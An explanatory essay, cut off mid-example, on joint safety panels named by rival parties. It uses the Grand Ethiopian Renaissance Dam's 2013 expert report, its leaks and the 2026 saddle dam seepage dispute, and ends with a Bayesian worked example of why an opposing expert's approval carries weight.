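# Joint expert panels of rival parties and the safety of a shared risky system

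## What a joint safety panel is and what it is asked to do

A joint safety panel is a group of experts who examine a dangerous system and report on its safety to parties that do not trust one another. The party that builds, owns or operates the system names some of the members. A party that would suffer if the system failed names others, and experts from neither side may join them. Governments have used such panels for dams and other works on shared rivers. Panels could also examine a nuclear plant near a border, or an AI model whose failures would affect people outside the company or country that develops it.

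Such a body is needed because the party that knows the most about the system also has an interest in calling it safe. The host, the party that runs the system, has the drawings, test results and repair history. It has also paid for the system and wants to use it, so it would probably call the system safe even if it were not. The exposed party, which a failure would harm but which does not control the system, has good reason to doubt the host but cannot inspect the system itself. Its doubts are also self-interested. For example, a downstream country that objects to a dam because it will lose water benefits from any suspicion about the dam's concrete.

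Many neighbours are in this position. *The role of institutionalized cooperation in transboundary basins in mitigating conflict potential* (Schmeier, 2024) cites a 2015 estimate that more than 70 per cent of the dams then planned or under construction were on rivers that cross a border. *Enhancing Transboundary Consultation in the Context of Nuclear Power Development* (Cheong and Nivedita S.) gives the example of the Fangchenggang nuclear plant in southern China, about 50 kilometres from Vietnam.

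### Hazard, risk and standard

The International Law Commission (2001) calls the host the "State of origin" and the exposed party the "State likely to be affected" in its articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The Commission is the United Nations body that drafts and codifies rules of international law.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam or the fuel in a reactor. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is. The Commission defines risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the size of the damage, which covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. Suppose one plant has a one in ten chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a one in a million chance of an accident that kills a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives one expected death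 a year for both (0.1 × 10 and 0.000001 × 1,000,000). Few neighbours would regard the two plants as equivalent, and the Commission's definition does not require them to, because it gives no formula for combining probability and damage.

The Commission also treats risk as objective, meaning the danger that a properly informed observer saw or should have seen. A host's sincere underestimate therefore does not reduce the risk. Such an observer is hard to find, because neither party is impartial and only the host is informed. A joint panel is an attempt to create one from people both sides have chosen.

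A safety standard is a stated test that a system passes or fails. For a dam, it might be that the spillway can carry a flood that engineers expect once in 10,000 years. A panel certifies a system by signing a statement that names the system and the standard it meets. A panel that calls a dam "generally well designed" has not certified it, because it has named no standard. A certificate describes the system as it stood on a certain day. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new science may reveal a weakness in a structure or its materials.

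A panel reaches consensus when no member refuses to sign its text. Members who sign may still disagree or differ in how confident they are. Sometimes they all sign because the text leaves out the hard question.

### Assessing, certifying and accepting

"Deciding whether a system is safe" covers three separate acts. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Certifying a system means comparing that estimate with a standard. Accepting a risk means deciding that certain people will live with it, usually for the sake of benefits that go partly to someone else.

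A panel that estimates a dam's chance of collapse at 1 in 20,000 a year has made an assessment. If the standard allows 1 in 10,000, the panel can certify the dam. Whether the town below should bear a 1 in 20,000 risk every year so that another country can sell electricity is a political decision, and a hydrologist has no more authority to make it than anyone else. When the government of the country at risk names two engineers to a panel, it does not give them the power to consent on its citizens' behalf.

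The blog Water Diplomacy, writing about disputes over shared rivers, observes that parties who find a study's results reasonable may still disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. But the facts are harder to separate from that decision than the example of the dam suggests. The same blog points out that technical studies contain judgements that no measurement can settle, such as how many years of consequences to count. A project that looks good over twenty years can look bad over a hundred. The International Law Commission had the same difficulty with the word "significant". It wanted factual and objective criteria for significant harm, but conceded that the term also involves a value judgement that changes over time. Experts cannot avoid such choices, but they can state them openly, so that the governments responsible for the decision can see where a different choice would have changed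 the result.

### Four ways to check a host's claim

A joint panel is one of several arrangements that an exposed party might seek or have to put up with.

| Arrangement | Real example | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assessment: the host studies its own system | Ethiopia's studies of its dam on the Blue Nile | Full access to the system, and speed | A check by anyone with a motive to find faults |
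| Neutral expert: an assessor who belongs to none of the parties | Atomic energy agency missions to countries that plan nuclear power | Distance from the quarrel and experience from elsewhere | A seat for the exposed party; access beyond what the host grants |
| Joint panel: host and exposed parties each name members | The ten-member panel on the same Nile dam | Experts whom each side chose, and one text for all | Any assurance against deadlock |
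| Mutual inspection: each party's experts may visit the other's works | A French–Spanish frontier agreement of 1866 | First-hand observation | A common finding; protection for the host's secrets |

Usually one party carries out the assessment alone. The International Law Commission lets states decide who does it and notes that operators normally do it themselves. Water Diplomacy recounts that Ethiopia studied its dam without consulting Egypt or Sudan, and that both downstream countries then challenged the results. The studies could not reassure either country, even if they were correct.

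The neutral experts in the table come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends review missions to countries that are building up the laws, staff and institutions for nuclear power. These missions examine national preparations rather than the safety of a particular reactor, so they illustrate the form of the arrangement better than its use in certification. According to Cheong and Nivedita S., the host invites the mission, has a say in choosing the experts, and supplies the self-evaluation from which they start. Most of the visit consists of interviews. The host can also keep the report private. By late 2021 the agency had sent more than 30 missions to 21 states, and 14 of those states had put their reports online. This process suits a government that wants advice, but it is much less useful to a suspicious neighbour.

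A joint panel includes experts chosen by the party exposed to the risk. The Nile panel had two members from each of the three countries and four from outside. A finding of safety is harder to dismiss when an opponent's expert has signed it than when it comes from the host alone. But equal seats do not guarantee that a panel will reach a finding. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) award describes one failure at length. France wanted to divert a lake in the Pyrenees whose water flowed on to Spanish farms. In the 1920s the two governments discussed a joint commission but could not agree on its task. France wanted it only to note the complaints of Spanish water users and check whether they were well-founded, while Spain wanted it free to take up any question about the scheme. A mixed commission of engineers met in 1949 and again in 1955, both times without result.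 Before the 1955 meeting France had made it clear that the engineers could study how the water would return to its river but could not debate the question of principle, so the panel's mandate left out the point in dispute and engineering skill could not resolve it.

The same border provides an example of mutual inspection. Under the 1866 agreement, when either country planned works in a border commune, the other's engineers could, on reasonable notice, inspect the site together with the people in charge of it. Such inspection lets each side form its own opinion without requiring the two to reconcile their conclusions. The host also gave up little by allowing it, because inspecting a hillside canal reveals little secret information, whereas inspecting a reactor or a military installation could reveal much more.

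### Joint fact-finding

Joint fact-finding is a procedure in which rivals agree on the questions, methods and data before they argue about policy. Water Diplomacy describes the steps. A convener, typically the agency with a decision to make, works with a professional facilitator to establish whether there is a factual dispute that study could narrow. They bring together representatives of everyone with a stake, who draw up ground rules and turn their general worries into research questions. The group then settles the analytic methods, expertise, timetable and data sources. After that, experts carry out the study and report to the group on their findings, the remaining uncertainties and their degree of confidence. The results go into a single technical report, which the representatives take to the public and to policymakers.

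A joint panel is valuable mostly because the rival parties approve the method before they see the result. A party that sees the result first can always find a flaw in the method, but one that approved the method beforehand loses some credibility by raising the same objection.

The procedure suits disputes in which the parties share values but disagree about the science. It also requires the host to hand over data, which the host may well see as weakening its position. Some questions have no answer. The blog Water Diplomacy concedes that no study can establish how much water Egypt and Sudan can count on while the Nile reservoir fills, because the river's flow varies too much from year to year. On this view, the best one can hope for is what the planning scholar Todd Schenk calls "facts for use", imperfect findings that everyone accepts for the time being so that they can act. Safety findings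 are nearly always of this kind. The blog is written by advocates of joint fact-finding, yet its main example is a dispute that technical studies had failed to settle.

### What makes expert advice count

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, offer a test for whether such advice will influence anyone. In their simplest case, one scientist advises one official, and the only difficulty is relevance, which they call salience. The scientist has to answer a question that bears on the official's decision while the answer is still useful. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official also has to judge credibility, meaning whose work meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. If there is also a second official with different interests, legitimacy becomes a problem too, because each official will ask whether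 the process was fair and took account of their side's concerns.

A safety panel faces the third situation from its first day. The exposed party may see a host's own study as illegitimate even if it is relevant and technically excellent. Cash and colleagues also warn that efforts to repair one quality can damage another. Bringing officials into the work helps the experts ask the right questions, but it can make the science look like politics. Most officials cannot check a technical finding themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part and which organisations stood behind it, which is one reason the choice of members matters so much.

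The evidence for the test comes from water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, none of which is much like a panel of adversaries certifying a dam. The 2002 paper claims that advice is effective "only if" it has enough of all three qualities for several audiences at once. The group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), says only that efforts which raise the three together are more likely to be effective, a claim that case studies can better support. Other researchers have since brought the framework closer to expert panels. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to the design of WHO committees, with "quality" in place of credibility. All these versions test whether advice has influence, so a panel could pass with every audience and still be wrong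 about the dam.

### Duties to assess and notify, without a veto

International law obliges the host to tell an exposed party certain things. In 2010, in a case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a proposed industrial activity that risks significant harm across a border. In 2015, ruling between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court extended this duty to proposed activities in general. It also held that a state whose assessment confirms such a risk must notify its neighbour and consult it in good faith about preventive measures. Cheong and Nivedita S., who trace these rulings, note that Judge Joan Donoghue questioned whether state practice supports a specific rule on impact assessments beyond the general duty of due diligence.

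Due diligence is a duty of conduct. It requires the host to take care in proportion to the risk, but not to guarantee that no harm will follow. A host's dam can therefore fail even if the host has done everything the law requires.

Under the International Law Commission's articles, the host must send the exposed state its assessment and the technical information behind it, both analysis and raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Either state can call for consultations. If these fail, the host may go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account. The host has to share only the information it has available, so if it never studied a danger, it has no document to send. The articles also apply only to harm through physical consequences. They plainly cover dams and reactors, but it is less clear that they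 cover an AI model that does its damage as software running in another country.

The refusal of a veto is deliberate, and the reasoning goes back to the Lake Lanoux arbitration. Spain argued that France could not begin the works without Spanish agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal reasoned that if the two governments failed to agree, the "unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State" would then deprive the host of its right to act on its own territory. It would accept such a heavy restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence, and it found none. France did owe Spain negotiation in good faith, which rules out abnormal delays, breaking off talks without justification and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals. According to the summary in the environmental law database Ecolex, the tribunal decided that France would commit no breach by carrying out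 its scheme without prior agreement.

Some treaties provide for outside experts. Under the Espoo Convention, a mainly European treaty on environmental assessment across borders, states that cannot agree whether a project threatens significant harm may put the question to an inquiry commission of experts. Cheong and Nivedita S. note that the commission's findings are not binding. There is little practice of this kind elsewhere. Schmeier reports that 157 of 834 treaties on shared waters mention infrastructure, and that states do not always follow even the principles they have formally adopted.

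None of these general duties requires a host to admit the exposed party's experts or to sit with them on a panel. A joint panel exists because the parties have agreed to one, usually on terms the host finds acceptable. In November 1955 France, the host, proposed a special mixed commission on Lake Lanoux, but made clear that it would resume its freedom of action, within the limits of its rights, if the commission reached no conclusion within three months.

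## The Nile dam panel of 2012–2013 and its confidential report

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011, on the Blue Nile near the border with Sudan. The main dam is a concrete wall 145 metres high across the river. A second, the saddle dam, is a rockfill embankment 50 metres high and 5.2 kilometres long that keeps water from running out through a dip in the reservoir's rim. When full, the reservoir holds 74 billion cubic metres, about one and a half times the river's average annual flow at the site. These figures come from the Ethiopian National Committee on Dam Safety's *Science as a Camouflage* (2026).

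Sudan and Egypt had different fears. A collapse would flood Sudan first. Egypt lies much further downstream and depends on the Nile for almost all its water. According to the Bloomberg reporter William Davison, 86 per cent of the water entering the Nile comes from Ethiopia, so even a dam that never failed could harm Egypt by holding water back.

### The panel and its mandate

Ethiopia proposed the panel about a month after work on the dam began. Daniel Berhane, who supported the dam and wrote about it for the news site Horn Affairs, blames Egypt for the delay before the first meeting in May 2012. Each of the three governments named two experts, and together they agreed on four more from other countries. A group of geotechnical specialists, who study how soil and rock bear loads, joined later, according to the *GERD Panel of Experts Report* (GERD is the dam's acronym) by International Rivers,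 a Californian environmental group that campaigns against large dams.

According to the Ethiopian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' weekly bulletin of 14 June 2013, the panel was to review the design documents, share information openly, explain the costs and benefits for each country, examine the effects on Sudan and Egypt, and build confidence between the governments. It could also make non-binding recommendations. The mandate did not include certifying the dam against a named standard. The task of building confidence could also conflict with the review, because it gave the experts a reason to soften any finding that would destroy confidence.

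Over about a year the panel met six times and visited the site four times, and all ten members signed a single report. The panel completed it on 31 May 2013 and delivered it to the three governments in confidence, as Al-Monitor (2014) reported. Ethiopia had already diverted the Blue Nile that month so that work could go on in the riverbed, and two weeks later its foreign ministry announced that construction would continue because it was "independent of the activities of the Panel".

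### What the ten experts signed

About fifty pages of the report later leaked, out of more than 800 by Berhane's count. International Rivers quoted the most worrying passages, and Berhane then printed longer extracts to show that the group had quoted selectively. His extracts are good evidence for the panel's doubts, because he had no wish to make the dam look unsafe.

The most serious doubt was whether the dam could slide. A reservoir pushes a dam horizontally. The dam's weight presses down on the rock below, and friction along the cracks, or joints, in that rock resists the push. Engineers usually write the strength of a joint as τ = c + σ′ tan φ, where τ is the shear stress the joint can bear before it slips, c is the cohesion that holds its faces together, σ′ is the pressure across the joint minus the pressure of the water inside it, and φ is the friction angle. When a joint first moves,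 its rough edges grind down and its strength falls from a "peak" value to a lower "residual" one.

The choice between the two values can determine whether a dam is judged safe against sliding. As an invented example, suppose cohesion is zero and the net downward force on a joint is twice the horizontal push. A peak friction angle of 35 degrees gives a resistance of 1.4 times the push (2 × tan 35°), so the dam holds. A residual angle of 25 degrees gives 0.93 times the push (2 × tan 25°), so the dam slides. The panel's criticism was of this kind. It accepted the contractor's calculation method in principle for an early stage of design, but called the strength values "too optimistic in view of long-term stability aspects". It told the contractor to use residual values and warned that the foundation might need structural measures to make it safe against sliding.

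Berhane counters that the panel was commenting on the ground beneath the dam, not on the dam itself. That is true but offers little comfort, since a dam moves with its foundation. His other argument is better. The panel endorsed the contractor's updated stability analysis of March 2013, subject to a few remaining points, as a "Level 1" document, which engineers refine before they build from it. Gaps are normal at that stage. But construction was already under way, and the panel gave that as the reason for treating the open safety questions as the highest priority.

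The experts also found "weak zones" in the rock that would carry the saddle dam and asked for more study of them. They suggested changing the saddle dam's design and reviewing the size of the spillways. They wanted the designers to allow for a larger "probable maximum flood", the biggest flood engineers think the weather and terrain could produce. The main design report was about two and a half years old and no longer matched the design.

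The panel was harsher about Ethiopia's study of how filling the reservoir would affect countries downstream. The study estimated that filling in average or wet years would cut the generating capacity of Egypt's High Aswan Dam by 6 per cent without reducing Egypt's water supply. In dry years, it found, filling would "significantly impact on water supply to Egypt" and stop power generation at Aswan for long periods. The panel called the analysis "very basic" for a project of such size and regional importance, and could not reconcile the study's water quantities for the stretch between the two dams. Ethiopia also had not tested how the project would perform in a changed climate or worked out how much sediment would settle in the reservoir.

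The panel wrote that Ethiopia's environmental assessment satisfied most international lenders' recommendations on structure and content but covered only the area upstream of the dam. It therefore recommended that the three countries jointly carry out a full environmental and social assessment and build a detailed model of the whole eastern Nile.

The report also found that the reservoir would add about 50 billion cubic metres of capacity for regulating the river, which would help the region through droughts and floods. International Rivers left this benefit out of its list of key findings and in places overstated the panel's criticism. For example, it called the evaporation estimates "questionable", whereas the panel had judged the figure to be of the right order but not conclusive.

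### Which documents the panel saw

The Ethiopian foreign ministry stated that the experts reached their conclusions "after seeing all the documentation" on design, construction and related studies. International Rivers, which had the leaked pages, reported that the panel received many important project documents but that Ethiopia did not share others, including the geotechnical assessments for both dams and the analyses of the project's costs and benefits.

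The disagreement matters because the panel's main safety concern was the strength of the rock. An expert who has seen the test results and still calls the strength values optimistic is disputing the designer's judgement, while an expert who hasn't seen them can only say that the designer has not justified the values.

International Rivers' version is probably closer to the truth. The panel asked Ethiopia to verify the stability of the main structures against "additional geological and geotechnical findings", and noted that most of the field and laboratory investigations were already complete. These statements are consistent with the panel knowing of evidence it had not fully examined. They do not prove that Ethiopia refused to hand anything over, because some reports may have been unfinished. The ministry may have meant only that the panel saw every document Ethiopia gave it.

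### What the governments told the public

The day after the panel finished, Ethiopia's water ministry issued a press release about the report, which Horn Affairs (2013) summarised. Nobody outside the three governments could compare the official summaries with the panel's words until the report leaked.

| What a government told the public in 2013 | What the panel wrote or had before it |
|---|---|
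| Ethiopia: the design follows international standards and principles | The design criteria refer to international standards, but they needed updating for the conditions at the site |
| Ethiopia: the dam "would not cause significant harm" to Sudan or Egypt | The downstream analysis was too basic for a project of this importance |
| Ethiopia: the report "makes no mention of any adverse effects" on the three countries | Ethiopia's own study predicted serious losses for Egypt if the reservoir filled in dry years |
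| Egypt: the report is inconclusive | The effects downstream needed further study, but the panel endorsed much of the early design work |

The first row shows how a true statement can lead to a favourable summary. The panel had noted with appreciation that the criteria cited the guidelines of bodies such as the International Commission on Large Dams, but it did not certify that the dam met any of them.

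Ethiopia's claim about adverse effects was wrong. The former diplomat David Shinn, who read the leaked pages, pointed readers to a page that sets out the main adverse and positive impacts for Egypt (Shinn (2014), in *Experts Report on Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam*). Egypt's word "inconclusive" fairly described the water studies, but applying it to the whole report obscured the panel's favourable remarks.

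Newspapers repeated the Ethiopian version as if it came from the experts. Tekle (2013), in *Ethiopia says Panel findings on Nile dam will end water dispute*, wrote that the panel itself had announced that the dam would have no negative impacts downstream. In the headline of *Tension between Egypt, Ethiopia diffused*, Engineering News wrote that the review had given the project "the thumbs up". Neither article mentioned the panel's doubts about the foundations.

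It is not certain which government wanted the report kept secret. The Guardian's *Nile dam study fails to stem the tide of Egyptian indignation* (2014) reports that one of the three governments asked for it to be suppressed. Ana Cascão, a researcher at the Stockholm International Water Institute, told the newspaper that Egypt had fought for secrecy because the report was largely favourable to the dam. Her account is plausible, and it suggests that countries other than the host can gain from hiding a safety report. But she was an outside analyst, and Ethiopia also benefited from the secrecy. Egypt disputed Ethiopia's inaccurate summary of the report, but the public could not check either government's version against the text.

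### The leaks and the replies

Bloomberg News reported on the confidential report later in 2013. Davison, who wrote the story, had received the report by e-mail, and Ethiopia's foreign ministry confirmed that it was genuine. His story opened with the possible flaws in the dam's foundations. A ministry spokesman replied that Ethiopia was working with Sudan and Egypt to carry out the recommendations.

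International Rivers received its copy of the report in March 2014 and published it at the end of the month with its own summary. The group urged Ethiopia to stop construction until the missing studies were complete, although the panel had not called for a halt. Some of the summary's strongest language also came from outside the panel. An unnamed dam expert supplied the phrase "an aggressively accelerated schedule", and International Rivers gave "chaotic and incomplete" as its own impression of the process. Berhane treated both phrases as false reports of what the panel had concluded. The summary had made clear whose words they were, but it mixed them with the panel's findings, which made the mistake easy to make.

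Ethiopian officials attacked the credibility of International Rivers. A government spokesman, Getachew Reda, called the group "absolutely biased" and accused it of joining an Egyptian smear campaign. A statement titled "A proxy campaign against Ethiopia?" compared it to a high priest who communes with God.

That statement came from Ethiopia's national panel of experts, but Lippincott (2014), reporting for Daily News Egypt, attributed it to the "GERD Panel of Experts". A reader would have concluded that the ten members of the international panel were criticising International Rivers for publicising their own findings. International Rivers explained in *No Room for Debate on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam?* that the national panel included two of those ten members. The group also denied taking money from any government and complained that the statement had not answered any of the technical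 concerns.

The confusion was worse than a mix-up of names because two people who had signed the joint report now belonged to a body that was campaigning for one side. The other eight could have corrected the record, but International Rivers knew of no public statement by any of them in the ten months after they signed.

Cascão, whose reading is a useful check on both camps, thought the leaked text was critical of the dam's social and environmental effects but "quite positive" on safety and even on the flow of water downstream. The Guardian added that Sudan, which a collapse would endanger most, was satisfied with the construction. That danger gives Sudan's opinion weight, though Sudan also expected to gain from the dam because a steadier river would let it irrigate more land. Neither view answers the panel's specific request about sliding, which required new calculations.

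### The joint studies break down

The panel had divided its recommendations into two sets. One set, mostly about engineering, was for Ethiopia alone, and Ethiopia accepted all of it. Berhane claimed that Ethiopia had finished this work within six months. He gave the date as December 2012, before the panel had reported, so he presumably meant December 2013. Berhane was a partisan, and the panel had no continuing role that would have let it check the work.

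The other recommendations, the model of the eastern Nile and the joint assessment of effects across borders, needed all three governments to cooperate. The governments had formed a committee of their water ministers in 2013, and in September 2014 it decided to appoint international experts for the studies. It chose the consultancies in April 2015. One then withdrew because it doubted that it could work independently, according to River Resource Hub's *Citing Lack of Independence, Experts Pull Out of Ethiopia’s GERD*.

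The three governments also signed an accord on the dam on 23 March 2015. A month later, *International experts analyze impacts of Ethiopian dam* (Chandler 2015) reported that a separate, non-partisan group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published its own review. That group could offer expertise, but the three governments had not appointed it, and their experts had not signed its findings.

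In November 2017, more than four years after the panel asked for the joint studies, talks between the three governments broke down over the consultants' report. Ethiopia kept building throughout the delay and filled the reservoir between 2020 and 2024. Each year of delay made the studies less useful for their original purpose, because once the dam was full, they could change how Ethiopia operated it but not its height or site.

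### The saddle dam dispute of 2026

The argument about safety returned in 2026 over the saddle dam. In *The world's largest saddle dam at risk*, El-Askary, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied the dam remotely, using satellite data and computer models. They estimated that about 41 billion cubic metres of water, give or take 6.2 billion, had soaked into the ground while the reservoir filled. They also reported uneven settlement of up to 40 millimetres and signs of leakage, and called for international monitoring. In Down To Earth's *Blunder on the Blue Nile?*, El-Askary said that the findings "do not predict imminent failure".

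Down To Earth presents the results as confirming the 2013 panel's warnings of hazardous seepage through the saddle dam's fractured foundation and of uneven settlement if engineers did not treat the ground properly. The new study addresses the same dangers, but the panel's warnings do not show that the study's measurements are correct.

In June 2026 the Ethiopian National Committee on Dam Safety, a body of the country's scientists and engineers, published a long rebuttal. The committee put the infiltration at 3.6 billion cubic metres, less than a tenth of the article's figure, and demanded that the journal retract the article. Both sides have an obvious audience, so it is more useful to compare how they reached their figures.

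**Infiltration.** Nobody can see water soaking into the bed of a reservoir, so El-Askary's team worked out the loss indirectly. In Al Jazeera's *من الهبوط إلى تسرب المياه.. علماء يشرحون للجزيرة نت أزمة سد النهضة*, the co-author Surendra Maharjan describes a comparison of the water that entered the reservoir, the water that should have remained and the water that disappeared. In its simplest form the calculation is:

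seepage = inflow − outflow − net evaporation − increase in storage

Any error in the other terms carries over into the seepage estimate. According to the committee, the study used a model that put the average inflow at 85 billion cubic metres a year, and above 70 billion in every year from 2020 to 2024. The highest annual flow recorded at the site between 1911 and 2003 was 69 billion. The committee made its own rough estimate from rainfall. An average of 1,259 millimetres fell on a catchment of 172,250 square kilometres, and about a quarter of the rain there reaches the river, which gives 54 billion cubic metres a year. For the inflow to reach 85 billion, 39 per cent of the rain would have to run off, well above the observed 20 to 30 per cent that the committee reports.

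This serious objection makes the figure of 41 billion cubic metres hard to accept, but it does not show what the right figure is. Replacing 85 billion with 54 billion would remove 124 billion cubic metres over four years, three times the seepage in dispute. The calculation would then give a large negative loss, which is impossible. Either another term, such as the study's outflow, must also be wrong, or the committee has not fully identified the error.

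The committee's own figure is less well supported than its criticism. It assumed that the reservoir lost an average of 2 millimetres a day through its bed and banks, starting at about 4 and falling to 0.5 as fine sediment sealed the bed. The geology supports a low rate, since the committee describes most of the bed as old rock that holds and carries little water. But the rate is still an assumption, and the total is proportional to it. A loss of 41 billion cubic metres over the same area and period would require about 23 millimetres a day.

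One Egyptian estimate is also hard to reconcile with the study. Abbas Sharaky, a professor of water resources at Cairo University, told Sky News Arabia in *هبوط أرضي قرب سد النهضة.. دراسة ترسم سيناريوهات مقلقة* that the research confirmed what he had been saying. Yet his figure of just over 40 billion cubic metres covers both evaporation and seepage. A large reservoir in a hot climate loses a lot of water to evaporation, so by his figure seepage alone must be well below 41 billion.

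The team also used GRACE, a pair of satellites that detect changes in the Earth's gravity as water accumulates or drains away. The committee objects that GRACE resolves features only about 300 kilometres across, far too coarse to locate groundwater beside a dam. It adds that the strongest signal on the study's map lies about 60 kilometres north-north-west of the dam, near Sudan's Roseires reservoir. If the satellites could resolve such detail, the signal should be strongest over the new reservoir, where some 71 billion tonnes of water had collected. The argument is sound, so the gravity data provide little evidence of where any lost water went.

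The 40-millimetre settlement figure comes from radar satellites, which compare the distance to fixed points on the ground from one pass to the next. The method can detect very small movements, but only along the satellite's line of sight and relative to a reference point the analyst chooses. The committee complains that the study gives no margin of error for the settlement and does not check it against instruments on the ground. The committee reprocessed data from the same satellite and period and did not find the same pattern. However, it did not publish its settings or results, so outsiders cannot judge which analysis is better.

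Forty millimetres is less than a thousandth of the embankment's height, and rockfill normally settles somewhat after construction. A sharp difference in settlement between neighbouring points would matter, because it could crack the concrete face that keeps the water out. The committee reports no visible cracking or distress, but it did not release the monitoring records behind that statement.

Satellite images from April 2024 showed standing water below the dam, 200 to 300 metres from the reservoir. El-Askary and colleagues found too little rain in a global weather dataset to explain it and suspected a leak. The committee answers that a gauge at the site recorded 16.8 millimetres on 25 April, but its conclusion gives a total of 17.8 millimetres on 24, 26 and 28 April and leaves out the 25th. A local gauge is normally better evidence than a global dataset, but the committee's two accounts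 of the rainfall need reconciling. The committee also found no pools in images taken in the third week of March from 2019 to 2026. A permanent leak should have shown in March too, so this counts against one, but not against a leak that comes and goes with the water level.

**Earthquakes.** The study's weakest claim is that filling the reservoir may have increased earthquakes in the region. The committee reproduces the model behind it:

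log(λᵢ) = β₀ + β₁Xᵢ₁ + β₂Xᵢ₂

Here λᵢ is the expected number of earthquakes in month i. Xᵢ₁ is 1 if the reservoir was filling that month and 0 if not, and Xᵢ₂ is the same for volcanic activity. A positive β₁ means that earthquakes were more common in months of filling, but doesn't show that filling caused them. The committee points out that most of the counted earthquakes happened 400 to 650 kilometres away, in a rift where the Earth's crust is pulling apart, whereas reservoirs usually trigger earthquakes within about 25 to 37 kilometres. It also accuses the team of inventing a fault near the site of a 2023 earthquake. Its evidence is an earlier map that shows no active fault there, but the discrepancy could reflect a mistake rather than a fabrication.

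The study also simulated a breach. According to Down To Earth, the flood would reach the Roseires dam within five hours and Khartoum within three days. The committee calls the model crude and its assumptions arbitrary. Even a perfect breach simulation would estimate only the damage from a collapse, not its probability. Egyptian public debate sometimes mixes the two. In October 2026, the headline of Al-Shorouk's *وزير الري السابق* (2026) reported that a former irrigation minister had warned that uneven settlement of the saddle dam leads to its collapse, and had complained that Ethiopia had not replied for five years.

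On the published evidence, the claim of massive infiltration is probably wrong, and neither the claim of dangerous settlement nor Ethiopia's assurances have been proven. Data from the site could resolve the matter: water pressures inside the embankment, flow from its drains, repeated ground surveys, and daily records of what enters and leaves the reservoir. The committee repeatedly faults the study for lacking ground measurements, yet it "categorically" rejects the international monitoring that could provide them to Sudan and Egypt.

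No joint body appears to have the right to collect that evidence. Elkabany and Sio's *Egypt says it won't allow new Ethiopian dams on Nile River* (2026) reports that talks between the three countries resumed in 2023 and stalled again in 2024. In August 2026 Egypt's irrigation minister, Hani Sewilam, was still asking for a binding arrangement to exchange operating data, arguing that Sudan cannot run its own dams properly without one. Ethiopia maintains that a binding agreement is unnecessary. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Rejects Egypt's Latest GERD Accusations, Again Urges Return to Negotiated Framework* (2026) reports that a week earlier Ethiopia's water minister, Habtamu Itefa, had dismissed Egypt's accusations as unfounded and urged Cairo to return to negotiations under frameworks the countries had already agreed. In late October Elamein's *Dammed Between Energy and Water Scarcity* (2026) described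 the three countries as still divided and without a binding agreement.

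## Why agreement between opponents counts as evidence

All ten members of the Nile panel signed its report, including the two named by Egypt. Even a reader who knows nothing about rock mechanics can learn from those two signatures, because Egypt had reason to find fault with the dam. An expert who leans towards "unsafe" will nearly always object to a dangerous dam and will often object to a sound one too. If he calls a dam safe, the likeliest explanation is that he looked for a serious fault and found none. The same verdict from the builder's expert is much weaker evidence, because he would probably have called the dam safe even if it weren't.

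### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a system is safe divided by the chance that it is unsafe:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the system were safe, divided by the probability that he would make it if the system were unsafe. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the system is safe.

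This example uses an invented dam and invented numbers to show the arithmetic. "Safe" means that the dam meets a standard everyone has agreed on. Before hearing from any expert, a reader puts the chance that it is safe at 0.70, or odds of 2.33 (0.70 ÷ 0.30). The host's expert says "safe" with probability 0.95 if the dam is safe and 0.80 if it is not. The rival's expert, who represents the exposed party, says "safe" with probability 0.60 if the dam is safe and 0.05 if it is not.

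The host's expert has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so his word raises the odds from 2.33 to 2.77, a probability of 0.73. The rival's expert has a ratio of 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05), so his word raises the same starting odds to 28, a probability of 0.97.

| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the dam is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.70 |
| The host's expert says "safe" | 1.19 | 0.73 |
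| The rival's expert says "safe" | 12 | 0.97 |
| Both say "safe" | 14.25 | 0.97 |
| The rival's expert refuses to say "safe" | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The host's expert refuses to say "safe" | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The host's signature adds almost no evidence once the rival has signed. The host's experts are useful on the panel mainly because they know the system and can produce its records.

The rival's refusal lowers the chance that the dam is safe only to 0.50, because this rival would refuse to approve four safe dams in ten, but it still counts as evidence. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* argues that if seeing an advertisement would raise your opinion of a car, not seeing one must lower it, because evidence you have yet to receive should not change your estimate on average. In the example, the rival signs with probability 0.435 and raises the estimate by about 0.27, or refuses with probability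 0.565 and lowers it by about 0.20. Multiplied by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are equal, so the expected change is zero. A government that would have cited the rival's signature as proof of safety therefore can't dismiss his refusal as mere politics.

The result depends mostly on the 0.05 chance that the rival would approve an unsafe dam. If that chance were 0.15, his ratio would fall from 12 to 4, and his approval would raise the chance that the dam is safe to 0.90 instead of 0.97. Nobody can look up the chance that a rival would approve an unsafe dam, and several common features of joint panels raise it.

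### When both experts use the host's data

Suppose that when the dam has a real defect, the host's data hide it one time in five. The rival's expert then sees the records of an apparently sound dam and says "safe" with probability 0.60, as he would for a dam that really was sound. His overall probability of approving an unsafe dam becomes:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16

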